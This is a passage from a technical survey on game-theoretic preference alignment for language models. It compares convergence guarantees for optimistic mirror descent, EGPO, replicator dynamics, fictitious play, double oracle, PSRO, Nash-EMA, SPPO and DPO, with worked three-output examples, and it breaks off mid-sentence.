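Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied the optimistic update to the preference game in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*. They proved that the exploitability of the average policy after T rounds falls as 1/T, compared with 1/√T for plain self-play.

An optimistic learner predicts that the next round's payoffs will match the current ones, so its regret depends on how much the payoffs change between rounds. In self-play, the payoffs change only because the policy does. The regret bound also contains a negative term that grows in size with the policy's movement, and for small enough steps this term cancels the prediction errors. This leaves a constant bound on total regret, so the average regret over T rounds is at most that constant divided by T.

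Their theorem puts the bound at 4√D/T, where D is the largest possible KL divergence of any policy from the starting one (ln n for n equally likely outputs). This cannot be right when n is large. Suppose one output always beats every other and the rest tie. With the recommended step size, each round multiplies the winner's odds by e^(1/4), so 1,000 rounds multiply them by about 10^109. If there are 10^470 possible outputs, the winner still has almost no probability and exploitability is close to 1, but the formula bounds it at 0.13.

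The standard argument gives a bound of 4D/T for the same step size. With this bound, guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.01 with three outputs takes about 440 rounds instead of 22,000. For texts of 100 tokens, guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.1 takes about 43,000 rounds instead of 216,000, again assuming that someone could compute every payoff.

### Looking ahead in the penalised game

Zhang and colleagues left out the KL penalty partly because it breaks this proof. With a penalty, the payoffs include the logarithm of each output's probability, which can change a lot when the probability barely moves, so the negative term is no longer large enough to offset the error. This limitation applies only to that proof. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) combines the penalty with a trial step, and its last policy converges exponentially fast to the regularised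 equilibrium. Both steps of EGPO start from the same mixture of the current and reference policies that Nash-MD uses.

The trial step allows a weaker penalty for the same step size. In the three-output example with τ = 0.01 and η = 1, each round multiplies the divergence by about 0.94 with the trial step, compared with 1.02 without it. As a result, Zhou and colleagues' method needs roughly 1/ε updates to come within ε of the original equilibrium by making the penalty small, while the bound for ordinary mirror descent was roughly 1/ε².

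*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) uses extragradient when players care about bad outcomes as well as the average. It replaces the expected payoff with a risk measure, which can, for example, give extra weight to an output's worst comparisons. If the penalty is strong enough relative to the sensitivity to risk, there is still a single equilibrium, and the last policy converges to it exponentially fast.

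These results concern tables of probabilities. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) analysed policies with adjustable parameters, trained on sampled comparisons, in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They first proved that ordinary self-play gradient steps on the penalised game converge if the penalty is large compared with how sharply the policy responds to its parameters. This condition is needed because the best reply changes whenever the policy does. To remove the condition, they added a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy, and updated that version from time to time. Several small gradient steps then approximate the step against the new policy, whereas extragradient uses a single trial step. Their assumptions hold for tables and some richer families of policies, but nobody has verified them for a large language model.

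### The last policy without a penalty

The later conference version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues adds a theorem that, in the original game, the last policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks exponentially if the equilibrium is unique. The theorem does not give the rate, and its proof relies on earlier work by Wei and colleagues.

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the assumption of a unique equilibrium with one of full support, meaning that some equilibrium policy gives every output positive probability. Under that assumption, optimistic multiplicative weights converges exponentially fast after a burn-in period. The burn-in grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium that the learner approaches, whereas the dependence in Wei and colleagues' bound was exponential.

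The improved burn-in is still very long. It contains a factor of 1/ε⁶, and ε is at most 1/n, so this factor alone is at least 10¹⁸ with a thousand outputs. Chen and colleagues believe that neither the burn-in nor the later rate is tight.

In the table, T is the number of rounds, δ is the smallest equilibrium probability and σ² measures the noise in the payoffs.

| Method and source | Rate | Policy covered | Target equilibrium | Payoffs and other assumptions |
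|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic mirror descent, Zhang and colleagues | exploitability falls as 1/T | average | original | exact payoffs |
| Optimistic mirror descent, Zhang and colleagues | exponential, speed not given | last | original | exact payoffs, unique equilibrium |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights, Chen and colleagues | exponential after a burn-in | last | original | exact payoffs, full support |
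| Optimistic multiplicative weights, *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* | exponential, but possibly as slow as exp(-1/δ) per round | last | original | exact payoffs, unique equilibrium with full support |
| EGPO, Zhou and colleagues | divergence falls as (1 - ητ)^T | last | regularised | noise leaves an error proportional to σ²/(ητ²) |
| EGPO with a weak penalty, Zhou and colleagues | about 1/ε updates for an error of ε | last | original | noise must be very small |
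| Self-play gradient with a moving second penalty, Tiapkin and colleagues | converges with high probability | last | regularised | sampled comparisons, regular parameterisation |
| Extragradient with a risk measure, Horwitz and colleagues | exponential | last | regularised | biased samples lead only to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium |

### What noise does to the correction

All the last-policy guarantees for the original game assume exact payoffs, except EGPO's, which allows very small errors. This is a serious restriction because the correction from looking ahead is small. It lowers the divergence by about η²/2 times the variance of the payoffs, while random errors in the measured payoffs raise the divergence, on average, by about η²/2 times the variance of the errors. Both effects scale with η², so taking smaller steps does not change which is larger.

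At the start of the three-output example, the variance of the payoffs is only 0.009. If each payoff is an average of k win-or-lose verdicts, the errors have a variance of about 0.67/k, so the learner needs more than 75 verdicts per output in every round to make any progress on average. As the policy approaches equilibrium, the payoffs become more equal and the required number grows without limit.

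A penalty helps here because its pull towards equilibrium is proportional to η rather than η². In EGPO, noise therefore adds a fixed error without changing the convergence rate. But making the penalty strength τ ten times smaller, to get closer to the original equilibrium, makes this error a hundred times larger.

### How slow the last policy can be

Even with exact payoffs, optimistic multiplicative weights can take a very long time to converge. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, constructed a family of games with two options per player. For any small δ, one of these games leaves the learners with large exploitability after about 1/δ rounds. Therefore, no bound on the last policy's exploitability can depend only on the number of options and rounds. The proof covers fixed step sizes, and the same cycling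 appeared in simulations with adaptive ones.

Their two players have different options, so this is not a preference game, but it can be turned into one with four outputs. Each output names a choice for both players, and the judge adds up the results of playing the game twice with the roles swapped. A learner that starts from equal probabilities then makes exactly the same updates as the two separate players, so it also converges slowly.

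The same mechanism appears in a simpler preference game. Suppose that E beats F 50.5% of the time, F beats G 75% of the time and G beats E 75% of the time. The equilibrium policy plays E and F 49.5% of the time each and G 1% of the time. If the learner starts from equal probabilities with η = 0.1, the optimistic update goes through roughly these stages:

- Within 200 rounds F takes over, with a probability of about 85%. Exploitability is below 0.01, because only E beats F, and only just.
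- E slowly gains on F, drawing level around round 2,000. Throughout this time G loses to the policy, and its probability falls to about one in 10^18.
- E keeps growing. G would now beat the policy, but it is so rare that it needs almost another 2,000 rounds to recover. By then E's probability is about 85% and exploitability has risen to about 0.35.

The policy then returns to F and repeats the cycle. Each cycle takes about 4,000 rounds and at first reduces the divergence by only about 4%.

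Cai and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of forgetting. The learner's probabilities depend on the total of all past payoffs, so G's gains must first offset all its losses from when F was common. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent forgets faster because it adds payoffs directly to the probabilities, then moves the result to the nearest valid distribution. An output's probability cannot fall below zero, so it can rise again soon after the output starts winning. The exploitability of the method's last policy falls as 1/√T, with constants that depend only on the size of the game and its payoffs. However, finding the nearest valid distribution is impractical for a neural network that defines probabilities over texts.

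Poker researchers found a similar pattern. Regret matching chooses actions by their accumulated regret. A variant called regret matching+, which never lets an action's total fall below zero, performs much better in large games, even though the two have similar regret guarantees.

A KL penalty also reduces the influence of past payoffs, multiplying it by 1 - ητ each round. With τ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a payoff loses most of its influence within about 100 rounds, far fewer than the 2,000 rounds during which G was losing. This is why EGPO's rate has no term for the smallest probability.

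*When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* measures the effect for games with a single full-support equilibrium. When steps are small, each round lowers the divergence by between 1/20 and 5/4 of η² times the variance of the payoffs. This variance is close to zero when the policy mostly plays outputs with similar payoffs, as it does while E gains on F. The resulting rate can be as slow as exp(-1/δ) per round, and a lower bound depends on δ in the same way.

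This lower bound and the bound from Chen and colleagues, which has no exponential dependence, can both be true. The lower bound applies to a game chosen, after the number of rounds is fixed, to be slow for that many rounds, so it doesn't rule out faster progress afterwards. The example with E, F and G supports the view that the slowness isn't exponential, since the length of a circuit is proportional to 1/δ and every circuit makes some progress.

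The developer could also keep the least exploitable policy seen in training instead of the last one. For games with two options per player and a full-support equilibrium, *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* proves that the lowest exploitability reached within T rounds falls roughly as 1/√T, whatever δ is. But the same policies can all remain far from the equilibrium probabilities. In the example, the policy in round 1,000 is hard to beat but almost never plays G. Choosing the least exploitable policy also requires measuring exploitability accurately, which is difficult when there are too many outputs to check.

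### Is full support plausible for text?

COMAL's theorem essentially assumes full support. This assumption fails for text for the same reason, since a single gibberish string that loses to everything violates it.

The condition is rare even among outputs of similar quality, because every output has to break even against the equilibrium policy. Suppose there are n outputs and each payoff is random, with either side equally likely to be favoured and no ties. If n is even, the n break-even equations almost never have a nonzero solution. If n is odd, they have one solution up to scale, but its entries all have the same sign with probability only 1/2^(n-1), which is one in four for three outputs and about one in a million for 21.

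Chen and colleagues explain where their proof uses the assumption. A learner can get stuck on a few common outputs even though a rare one would beat them, and the time it needs to escape depends on the logarithm of the rare output's probability. If that output has zero probability in the equilibrium, the learner's probability of producing it can become arbitrarily small, and the proof no longer bounds the escape time.

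The method can still converge when the assumption fails. Chen and colleagues tested it on random games with ten outputs. They constructed most of the games to have a full-support equilibrium but imposed no such structure on the others, which almost certainly lack a full-support equilibrium because the number of outputs is even. They report exponential convergence on all the games, while the penalised methods stopped at a level set by the penalty. A unique equilibrium would explain this convergence, and games without exact ties normally have only one equilibrium.

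For text, though, a unique equilibrium is also doubtful. Two answers that differ only by a comma may have the same win rate against every answer, and any split of probability between them is then an equilibrium. Cai and colleagues cite proofs that optimistic multiplicative weights still converges without a unique equilibrium, but the proofs give no convergence rate.

Bad answers probably cause the least difficulty, because self-play soon stops producing them and their probability never needs to recover. The learner is then in effect playing a smaller game among good answers, where full support is more plausible. Answers like G are the risk, because they lose for most of training but belong in the equilibrium. Once such an answer's probability has fallen to one in 10^18, a finite number of samples will almost never include it, so the learner would get no signal that it had started to win.

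## Evolutionary search and populations of opponents

A single learner can lose an answer that it will need later, as happened with G in the example with E, F and G. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping many outputs or policies. Christiano proposed evolutionary search as the alternative to gradient ascent. The developer keeps a population in which fitter individuals leave more copies. The fitness of an individual x is its expected C(x, y), where y is a random member of the current population.

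### From fitness to the replicator equation

Take a single prompt, and let each individual be one output. The population's composition is then a policy, with π(x) as the share of output x. If each output's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness, which is C(π, π) = 0, then

dπ(x)/dt = π(x) C(x, π).

This is the replicator equation for the preference game. Multiplicative weights is the same process in discrete steps, because its growth factor is about 1 + ηC(x, π) when the step size η is small.

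A developer can produce this process without calculating any individual's fitness, by picking two individuals at random, having the judge compare them, and overwriting the loser with a copy of the winner. Output x gains a copy when it wins and loses a copy when its opponent wins, so its expected change is proportional to π(x)C(x, π), the chance of picking x times the average of 2P - 1 over opponents, where P is the probability that x wins. With N individuals, N/2 comparisons correspond to one unit of time in the equation.

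The individuals can also be neural networks, with small random changes to their weights as mutations. Evolution strategies, a family of methods that estimate gradients this way, fit comparisons well. Add a small random vector δ to the weights θ of one copy, subtract it from another copy, and compare their outputs. Swapping the two copies reverses the sign of the result, so the second-order terms cancel and the expected result is very close to

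2δ · ∂₁C(π_θ, π_θ).

This is twice the component along δ of the gradient that self-play follows. Moving θ along δ in proportion to the result is therefore a noisy form of self-play, and it circles the equilibrium for the same reasons.

The population can also keep circling when preferences change over time. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) studies a class of zero-sum games whose payoffs change as the population evolves, including a version of rock, paper, scissors. It proves that the population never settles, although its average over time converges to the equilibrium.

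### A population that has stopped changing

If a population following the replicator equation starts with every option present and converges, its limit is an equilibrium. This result is like the one for multiplicative weights. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) include the replicator result in what they call the "folk theorem of evolutionary game theory".

The starting condition is essential. A population made up entirely of B has also stopped changing, because there is nothing else to copy, but it is not at equilibrium, since A beats B 60% of the time. If one individual in 1,000 mutates into A, A's share reaches half after about 35 units of time.

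Without mutation, every finite population ends up with identical individuals. Random wins and losses push the population away from equilibrium. In the three-output example, they raise the expected KL divergence by about 1/N per unit of time near the equilibrium. One output dies out by chance after a time roughly proportional to N. One of the remaining two beats the other and usually takes over. The population is then stuck with an output that the extinct one may have beaten.

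Mutation solves this problem and, with small enough steps, also stops the circling. Suppose that random outputs replace a fraction m of the population in each unit of time, with all n possible outputs equally likely:

dπ(x)/dt = π(x) [C(x, π) - m] + m/n.

Hofbauer and Sigmund use an equation of this form to prove that every game has an equilibrium. At a rest point z, the change is zero, so C(x, z) = m - m/(n z(x)). This is less than m for every x, so the exploitability of z is below m.

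In the preference game, the population also converges to z. Substituting the equation into the divergence and using C(z, π) = -C(π, z) gives

d/dt KL(z, π) = -(m/n) Σ [π(x)/z(x) + z(x)/π(x) - 2].

A positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, so the divergence falls until π equals z. In the three-output example with m = 0.03, the population settles at about 47% A, 37% B and 16% C, with an exploitability of 0.009. Mutation therefore works much like a KL penalty.

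Mutating to a random string is useless for text, because nearly every mutant would be gibberish and finding a good answer would take far too long. Drawing mutants from a reference policy μ is more practical, and the proof still works with mμ(x) in place of m/n. A developer might instead edit existing answers or perturb a model's weights, but the proof doesn't cover those mutations because their results depend on the current population.

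### No mixed equilibrium is evolutionarily stable

Biologists call a policy evolutionarily stable if a small group of invaders using any other policy always dies out. Hofbauer and Sigmund give two conditions for a policy p to be stable against an invader q:

- q does no better against p than p does against itself, so C(q, p) ≤ C(p, p);
- if the two sides are equal, p does better against q than q does against itself, so C(p, q) > C(q, q).

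Let p be an equilibrium policy that mixes several outputs, and let q be an invader that always plays one of them. Every output in the support of p scores 0 against p, so C(q, p) = C(p, p) = 0 and the second condition applies. But C(p, q) = -C(q, p) = 0 and C(q, q) = 0, so p does no better against q than q does against itself. The second condition therefore fails for every mixed equilibrium of a symmetric zero-sum game.

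An output that beats all the others is evolutionarily stable, because any invader does worse against that output than the output does against itself. An output that ties with a rival is not stable, so the evolutionarily stable policies of a preference game are exactly its Condorcet winners. In the three-output example, when the rest of the population plays the equilibrium mixture, a group that always plays A neither grows nor shrinks except by chance.

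This neutrality depends on wins and losses being exactly equal in size. For three options in a cycle, Hofbauer and Sigmund state a theorem that compares the product of the three payoffs for winning with the product of the sizes of the three losses. If the first product is larger, the population spirals in to the equilibrium. If it is smaller, the population spirals out until nearly everyone plays the same option, and that option keeps changing. In the preference game the products are equal, so the population follows closed loops.

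A developer can use this to make a population converge. If a win counts as 1, a loss as -0.9 and a meeting between identical outputs as 0, rare outputs have a slight advantage because they seldom meet copies of themselves. In the three-output example, the products are about 0.064 and 0.024, so the population converges to about 49% A, 35% B and 16% C. The exploitability of this mixture in the original game is only 0.005. The method fails if the judge has to pick a winner between identical outputs, because meeting a copy then gives the same small bonus as meeting a different output.

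### Replacing the champion

The simplest form of evolutionary search keeps one champion and replaces it whenever a challenger beats it. In the three-output example, this search never settles on a champion. C replaces A with 70% of the verdicts, B replaces C with 80%, A replaces B with 60%, and the cycle repeats. Every champion is exploitable, but a developer who compared each new champion only with the previous one would think the search was making steady progress.

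The search can stop only if some output is unbeaten. *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* shows that a single option can be an equilibrium if and only if the game is not a generalised form of rock, paper, scissors, in which every option loses to some other. It also proves that an unbeaten option exists in every finite symmetric two-player zero-sum game that is quasiconcave, which roughly means that the options can be put in a line so that the payoff against any fixed opponent has one peak. Preferences that weigh an answer's length against its accuracy and tone need not have this structure, but preferences about length alone might. If they do, champion replacement would stop once the unbeaten length became champion.

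Larger populations fail in related ways. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) notes that researchers have studied learning cycles and overfitting to the current population in coevolution, where evolving individuals also serve as each other's tests. A population can also lose an opponent that it still needs. In the game with E, F and G, any population of practical size loses G while F is common. E then slowly replaces F until only E remains, although G would beat it 75% of the time.

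Lanctot and colleagues found the same kind of overfitting in reinforcement learning agents that played small grid-world games with a limited field of view. Each agent treated the others as part of its environment and learned a policy that worked well with its training partners but generalised poorly to other agents. The problem was worse when the agents could see less. Some of the games were not zero-sum, so this is evidence about training with a narrow set of partners more than about cyclic preferences.

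### Fictitious play

Keeping the old opponents may prevent these failures. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each new policy is a best reply to the equal mixture of all earlier ones. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the mixture approaches equilibrium in zero-sum games.

In the three-output example, starting from B and breaking ties in favor of the earlier letter, fictitious play chooses A two more times than champion replacement would before switching to C. After 100 rounds it has played A 51 times, B 31 times and C 18 times, close to the equilibrium proportions. This mixture has an exploitability of 0.018. Each reply is still a single output that some other output beats, so the developer has to use the mixture.

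A continuous version shows why the mixture improves. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe best response dynamics, in which a small part of the population keeps switching to the best reply b, so that dπ/dt = b - π. The exploitability of π is C(b, π), and while b stays the same it changes at the rate

C(b, b) - C(b, π) = -C(b, π).

It therefore falls exponentially. An output missing from the population can also return as soon as it becomes the best reply, which the replicator equation doesn't allow.

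Fictitious play takes larger steps. Round T moves the mixture 1/T of the way to the best reply, so T rounds amount to about ln T units of time, and exploitability would fall as 1/T instead of exponentially. The fall is slower still because the mixture overshoots each time the best reply changes. In the example, exploitability falls roughly as 0.16/√T and takes about 300 rounds to get below 0.01 and stay there.

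Three hundred rounds would be slow because each requires a best reply, which for a neural network means a complete reinforcement-learning run. Neural fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced in 2016, avoids restarting training each round. One network keeps learning to beat the average opponent, while another learns to imitate the first network's past behaviour and so represents the average. Both are approximations, so the convergence proof for exact best replies no longer applies directly.

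### Double oracle

Fictitious play gives every earlier policy the same weight, including poor early ones. Double oracle, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published in 2003, instead calculates the weights by solving the game restricted to the outputs found so far. It then finds a best reply from the full set of outputs, adds it to the restricted set and repeats.

In the three-output example, starting from B:

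1. With only B available, the equilibrium is to play B. The best reply is A, which gains 0.2.
2. With A and B available, the equilibrium is to play A. The best reply is C, which gains 0.4.
3. With all three available, the equilibrium is (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). No reply gains anything, so the method stops.

Champion replacement would also have gone from B to A to C, but it would then have discarded A and B. Double oracle keeps them, so C gets only a sixth of the probability.

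The gain of the best reply is the exploitability of the current mixture, so computing it also measures progress. However, exploitability can rise along the way, as it does from 0.2 to 0.4 in the steps above. The stopping test can also be wrong, because a reinforcement-learning run may miss a reply that gains.

The method can also be slow because it has to find every output the equilibrium requires. Lanctot and colleagues point out that in rock, paper, scissors this means listing all three moves, but they also cite evidence that in many games the equilibrium needs relatively few options. Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2024 that the number of rounds grows exponentially in the worst case.

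### Policy-space response oracles and leagues

Lanctot and colleagues combined these methods in policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The developer starts a collection with a random policy and keeps a table of how each policy performs against every other. An algorithm called the meta-solver uses the table to assign each policy a probability. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities. The developer adds the new policy to the collection, plays it against the others to fill in the missing entries, and repeats the process.

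The choice of opponents determines which earlier method this reproduces.

| Opponents of the policy in training | Method | Result in the three-output example |
|---|---|---|
| the policy itself | self-play | circles the equilibrium |
| only the latest finished policy | iterated best response | A, C, B, A without end |
| all finished policies equally | fictitious play | the mixture approaches equilibrium |
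| an equilibrium mixture of finished policies | double oracle | exact equilibrium with three policies |

Lanctot and colleagues thought an equilibrium mixture alone would give too narrow a range of opponents, because the new policy would never practise against behaviour the mixture leaves out. Their meta-solvers therefore give every policy in the collection a minimum probability. One of them runs the replicator equation on the table and moves the result back whenever a policy's share falls below the minimum.

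For language models, each entry in the table would be an average over many prompts, which hides how results differ between prompts. Suppose one model wins every comparison on coding prompts and another wins every comparison on poetry prompts. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the models tie in the table, and the meta-solver may assign each a probability of one half. But a model that coded like the first and wrote poetry like the second would beat this mixture 75% of the time. PSRO can still find that model, because the next policy learns to respond to each prompt separately, but this requires another training run.

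Filling in the table also takes many comparisons. Fifty policies form 1,225 pairs. At 10,000 comparisons per pair, which is enough for a standard error of at most 0.01 in C, the total is about 12 million.

The best-known system built on a collection of opponents is AlphaStar, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind trained to grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Its league contained frozen copies of earlier agents, and the main agents played more often against those they tended to lose to. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. In the preference game, an exploiter would be a policy trained only to beat the current policy. A developer could use its win rate against that policy as a lower bound on exploitability, even without adding the exploiter to the league.

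### Averaging weights instead of storing policies

Storing dozens of large language models and generating text from all of them is expensive. Munos and colleagues designed a cheaper alternative, Nash-EMA, inspired by fictitious play. The learner plays against a single network whose weights are an exponential moving average of its own past weights:

θ̄_t = (1 - β)θ_t + βθ̄_{t-1}.

When β = 0, the opponent is the current policy, which is self-play. When β = 1, the opponent stays at the initial policy, so the learner only finds a best reply to that policy. For values in between, the opponent's weights are an average of the policy's past weights, with those from k updates ago counted in proportion to β^k. At β = 0.999, one of the values used, the average covers about the last 1,000 updates.

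Averaging the weights of two policies can give a different result from mixing the policies. Suppose a policy assigns A, B and C the logits 10, 0 and 8 (unnormalised log-probabilities), so it plays A 88% of the time and C 12%. A later version has the logits 0, 10 and 8, so it plays B 88% of the time and C 12%. An equal mixture of the two also plays C 12% of the time. But the averaged logits are 5, 5 and 8, so the averaged policy plays C, the second choice of both policies, 91% of the time. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that the averaged network need not match the mixture, and cite earlier deep-learning work suggesting that it is a reasonable first approximation. This is more plausible for versions of a network that are close together in training than for versions that behave very differently.

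A moving average also makes the circling worse, because it is out of date and so has the opposite effect to looking one step ahead. For a table of probabilities close to equilibrium, let L be the average age of the weights, measured in updates, multiplied by the step size, and let ω be the speed of circling. If the lag is short compared with a full circuit, the lag makes the distance from equilibrium grow at a rate of about ω²L, while a KL penalty of strength τ shrinks it at the rate τ. In the three-output example, ω² is about 0.04. With a memory of 1,000 updates and a step size of 0.001, L is 1, so the policy spirals outwards unless τ is above about 0.04.

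Fictitious play can work with old opponents because its memory covers all of training and its guarantee applies to the mixture. Nash-EMA's memory has a fixed length, so that guarantee does not apply to it. This makes the KL penalty from the regularised game important for Nash-EMA.

### Populations against regularised gradients

Keeping a population takes more storage and computation than training a single learner, so it should produce a less exploitable policy in return. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They wrote programs that compute exploitability exactly for five games: a version of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has millions of possible decision points.

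The researchers compared seven algorithms. Neural fictitious self-play represented fictitious play, PSRO represented double oracle, and ESCHER represented counterfactual regret minimisation. Magnetic mirror descent, PPO and PPG (a variant of PPO) represented ordinary policy gradients with regularisation. The seventh was regularised Nash dynamics, the method behind DeepNash. For each algorithm and game, the researchers tried 50 settings with three random seeds, then ran the best five settings with ten new seeds. Each run lasted 10 million steps, and the roughly 7,000 runs took over 345,000 hours of processor time.

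The three policy-gradient methods did best and were about equal. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game, and PSRO was mostly uncompetitive. PSRO's occasional successes came in classical dark Hex, where the first player can guarantee a win, but even there, with some settings, it found an equilibrium with one seed and not with another. Neural fictitious self-play and regularised Nash dynamics sometimes matched the policy-gradient methods but usually did worse. Direct matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

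This seems to contradict the usual warning that ordinary self-play fails in such games. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have tuned PPO badly. The settings that work use a larger entropy bonus (a reward for keeping choices random) than is normal for single-agent tasks. This bonus acts much like a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, which makes self-play converge instead of cycling.

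The evidence is limited because four of the five games are similar and the researchers tested only the original versions of neural fictitious self-play and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist. Preliminary experiments also suggested that every algorithm would have kept improving after 10 million steps. A short run puts PSRO at a disadvantage because it has to divide its steps among several best replies. The researchers, including Samuel Sokota, who helped develop magnetic mirror descent, expected the policy gradients to win. They acknowledge that this is a reason to examine their tuning closely, and they published their code and the results of all the runs.

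For a developer training on preferences, the result is still a good reason to try a regularised single learner first. The limit on training steps is realistic, because each best reply for a large language model requires an expensive training run. However, none of the games had a learned judge, so the experiments can't show whether a population would find answers that exploit the judge's mistakes sooner or more often than a single learner.

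### Populations of language models

Most methods for language models train a single learner. The survey by Cai and colleagues lists more than a dozen two-player methods for training on general preferences. It describes them as moving from a fixed opponent to self-play, and presents none of the methods as evolutionary search or as a league. Nash-EMA is the closest to fictitious play, but it keeps only one averaged opponent.

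Other work links response oracles and related methods to language models. Rudolph and colleagues name alignment and red teaming (searching for inputs that make a model misbehave) among their applications. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate the policies for multi-agent games. Neither shows whether a population trained on pairwise preferences would beat a regularised learner given the same computing budget.

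Storing past opponents may take less space in the preference game than in poker or StarCraft. An opponent in those games has to react to the learner's moves, so the developer must keep a working copy of its policy. An opponent in the preference game doesn't have to react. If the training prompts repeat, the developer can save a few answers to each prompt from every earlier version and discard the models. Fifty versions with four answers each to 10,000 prompts make 2 million texts, which take up far less space than fifty large models. The learner can then train against a sample of the whole history, as fictitious play requires. The developer would still need the old models to answer new prompts, and finding a best reply would still take a full training run.

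## From tables of probabilities to language models

Most of the guarantees so far apply to a policy stored as a table, with one probability for every possible output. For language models, each policy has to be a neural network, whether the developer trains one learner or a population. The developer therefore has to turn the update into a loss on sampled texts and adjust the network's weights by gradient descent.

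The usual starting point is the multiplicative-weights update. Papers on language models tend to write it with the probability of winning:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t,

where P(y ≻ π_t), the win rate of y, is the probability that the judge prefers y to a text drawn from π_t. Since C = 2P - 1, a step size or penalty in these units is equivalent to half or double the earlier one respectively: η = 2 here is η = 1 in units of C, and τ = 0.05 here is τ = 0.1.

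Two quantities in the formula are impractical to compute exactly. The normalising constant Z_t is a sum over every possible text, and the win rate is an average over every possible opponent.

### Following the gradient

Munos and colleagues avoid both problems in the practical version of Nash-MD by giving up the exact update. For each prompt, the current policy π writes a text y and an opponent writes y′. The developer then moves the weights along

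g = ∇log π(y) [P(y ≻ y′) - 1/2 - τ log(π(y)/μ(y))],

where μ is the reference policy and τ the strength of the KL penalty. The network's next-token probabilities always add up to 1, so nobody has to compute Z_t. One opponent is enough because P(y ≻ y′) equals the win rate on average. If people are available to judge each pair immediately, their verdict (1 or 0) can replace P(y ≻ y′), and the developer needs no preference model.

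In Nash-MD the opponent is a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies. This mixture is hard to sample from because its normalising constant is a sum over all possible texts. Munos and colleagues instead mix the policies one token at a time, drawing each token from the distribution given by a weighted average of the two networks' logits.

Mixing the policies token by token gives a different distribution from mixing them over whole texts. Suppose that texts have two words, and that both policies start with "red" or "blue" half the time and agree on what follows "red". After "blue", the current policy writes "sky" 90% of the time and "sea" 10%, while the reference policy does the reverse. An equal geometric mixture over whole texts starts with "red" 62.5% of the time, because it gives less probability to texts on which the two policies disagree. The token-by-token mixture starts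 with each word half the time, because its first-word probabilities don't depend on what follows. Munos and colleagues left the effect of this difference for future work.

The practical algorithm also takes a single gradient step where the theorem requires solving an optimisation problem exactly. A plain gradient step differs from multiplicative weights even when the policy is a table of probabilities. If the adjustable parameters are the logits of whole texts, the gradient changes each logit in proportion to the text's probability. A good text that the policy writes once in a million samples therefore gains a million times more slowly, relative to a common one, than under multiplicative weights. The natural policy gradient corrects for this but takes more computation.

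### A squared loss for each text

Another approach is to work out where the multiplicative-weights update would put each text's probability and train the network to match. Taking logarithms of the update gives

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η P(y ≻ π_t) - log Z_t.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, replace log Z_t with η/2 and the win rate with an estimate P̂(y) from samples. They then minimise the squared difference between the two sides:

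[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) - η(P̂(y) - 1/2)]².

Wu and colleagues call their method SPPO to distinguish it from Swamy and colleagues' SPO, which has the same full name. The two groups worked independently. SPO uses a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO, which Wu and colleagues considered harder to run stably on large language models.

The constant η/2 approximates log Z_t well when the step size η is small. The average win rate of the policy's own texts is exactly 1/2, so by Hoeffding's lemma log Z_t lies between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8. In the three-output example with equal starting probabilities and η = 2, log Z_t is 1.0045 and the constant is 1. The approximation can be poor when η is large. If the win rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and η = 10, the target probabilities add up to about 15. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so no policy can match all the targets, and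 the fitted policy is no longer the multiplicative-weights update but a compromise between them.

SPPO is closely related to the policy gradient. At the start of a round, π equals π_t, so the logarithm in the loss is zero and the loss falls fastest in the direction (P̂(y) - 1/2)∇log π(y). This is the self-play gradient without a KL penalty. As training continues, the probability of y approaches its target and the gradient shrinks, so η determines how far the policy moves in each round.

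To estimate win rates, the developer samples K texts per prompt from π_t and has the judge compare every pair, as described in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). (Its printed formula squares only the win-rate term, but the derivation requires squaring the whole difference.) With K = 5, each text has four opponents. If the judge returns only wins and losses, the estimate of a true 50% win rate has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Training can tolerate this noise because the squared loss is smallest at the average target, so errors cancel if the network learns from many similar texts and prompts.

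### Differences between two texts

The normalising constant is the same for every text, so it disappears when the developer compares the changes in two texts' probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues used this idea in 2023 in Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. In standard RLHF, the best policy satisfies π(y) = μ(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The score is therefore r(y) = β log(π(y)/μ(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two scores, in which log Z cancels. The developer can then train the policy directly on comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model, by minimising

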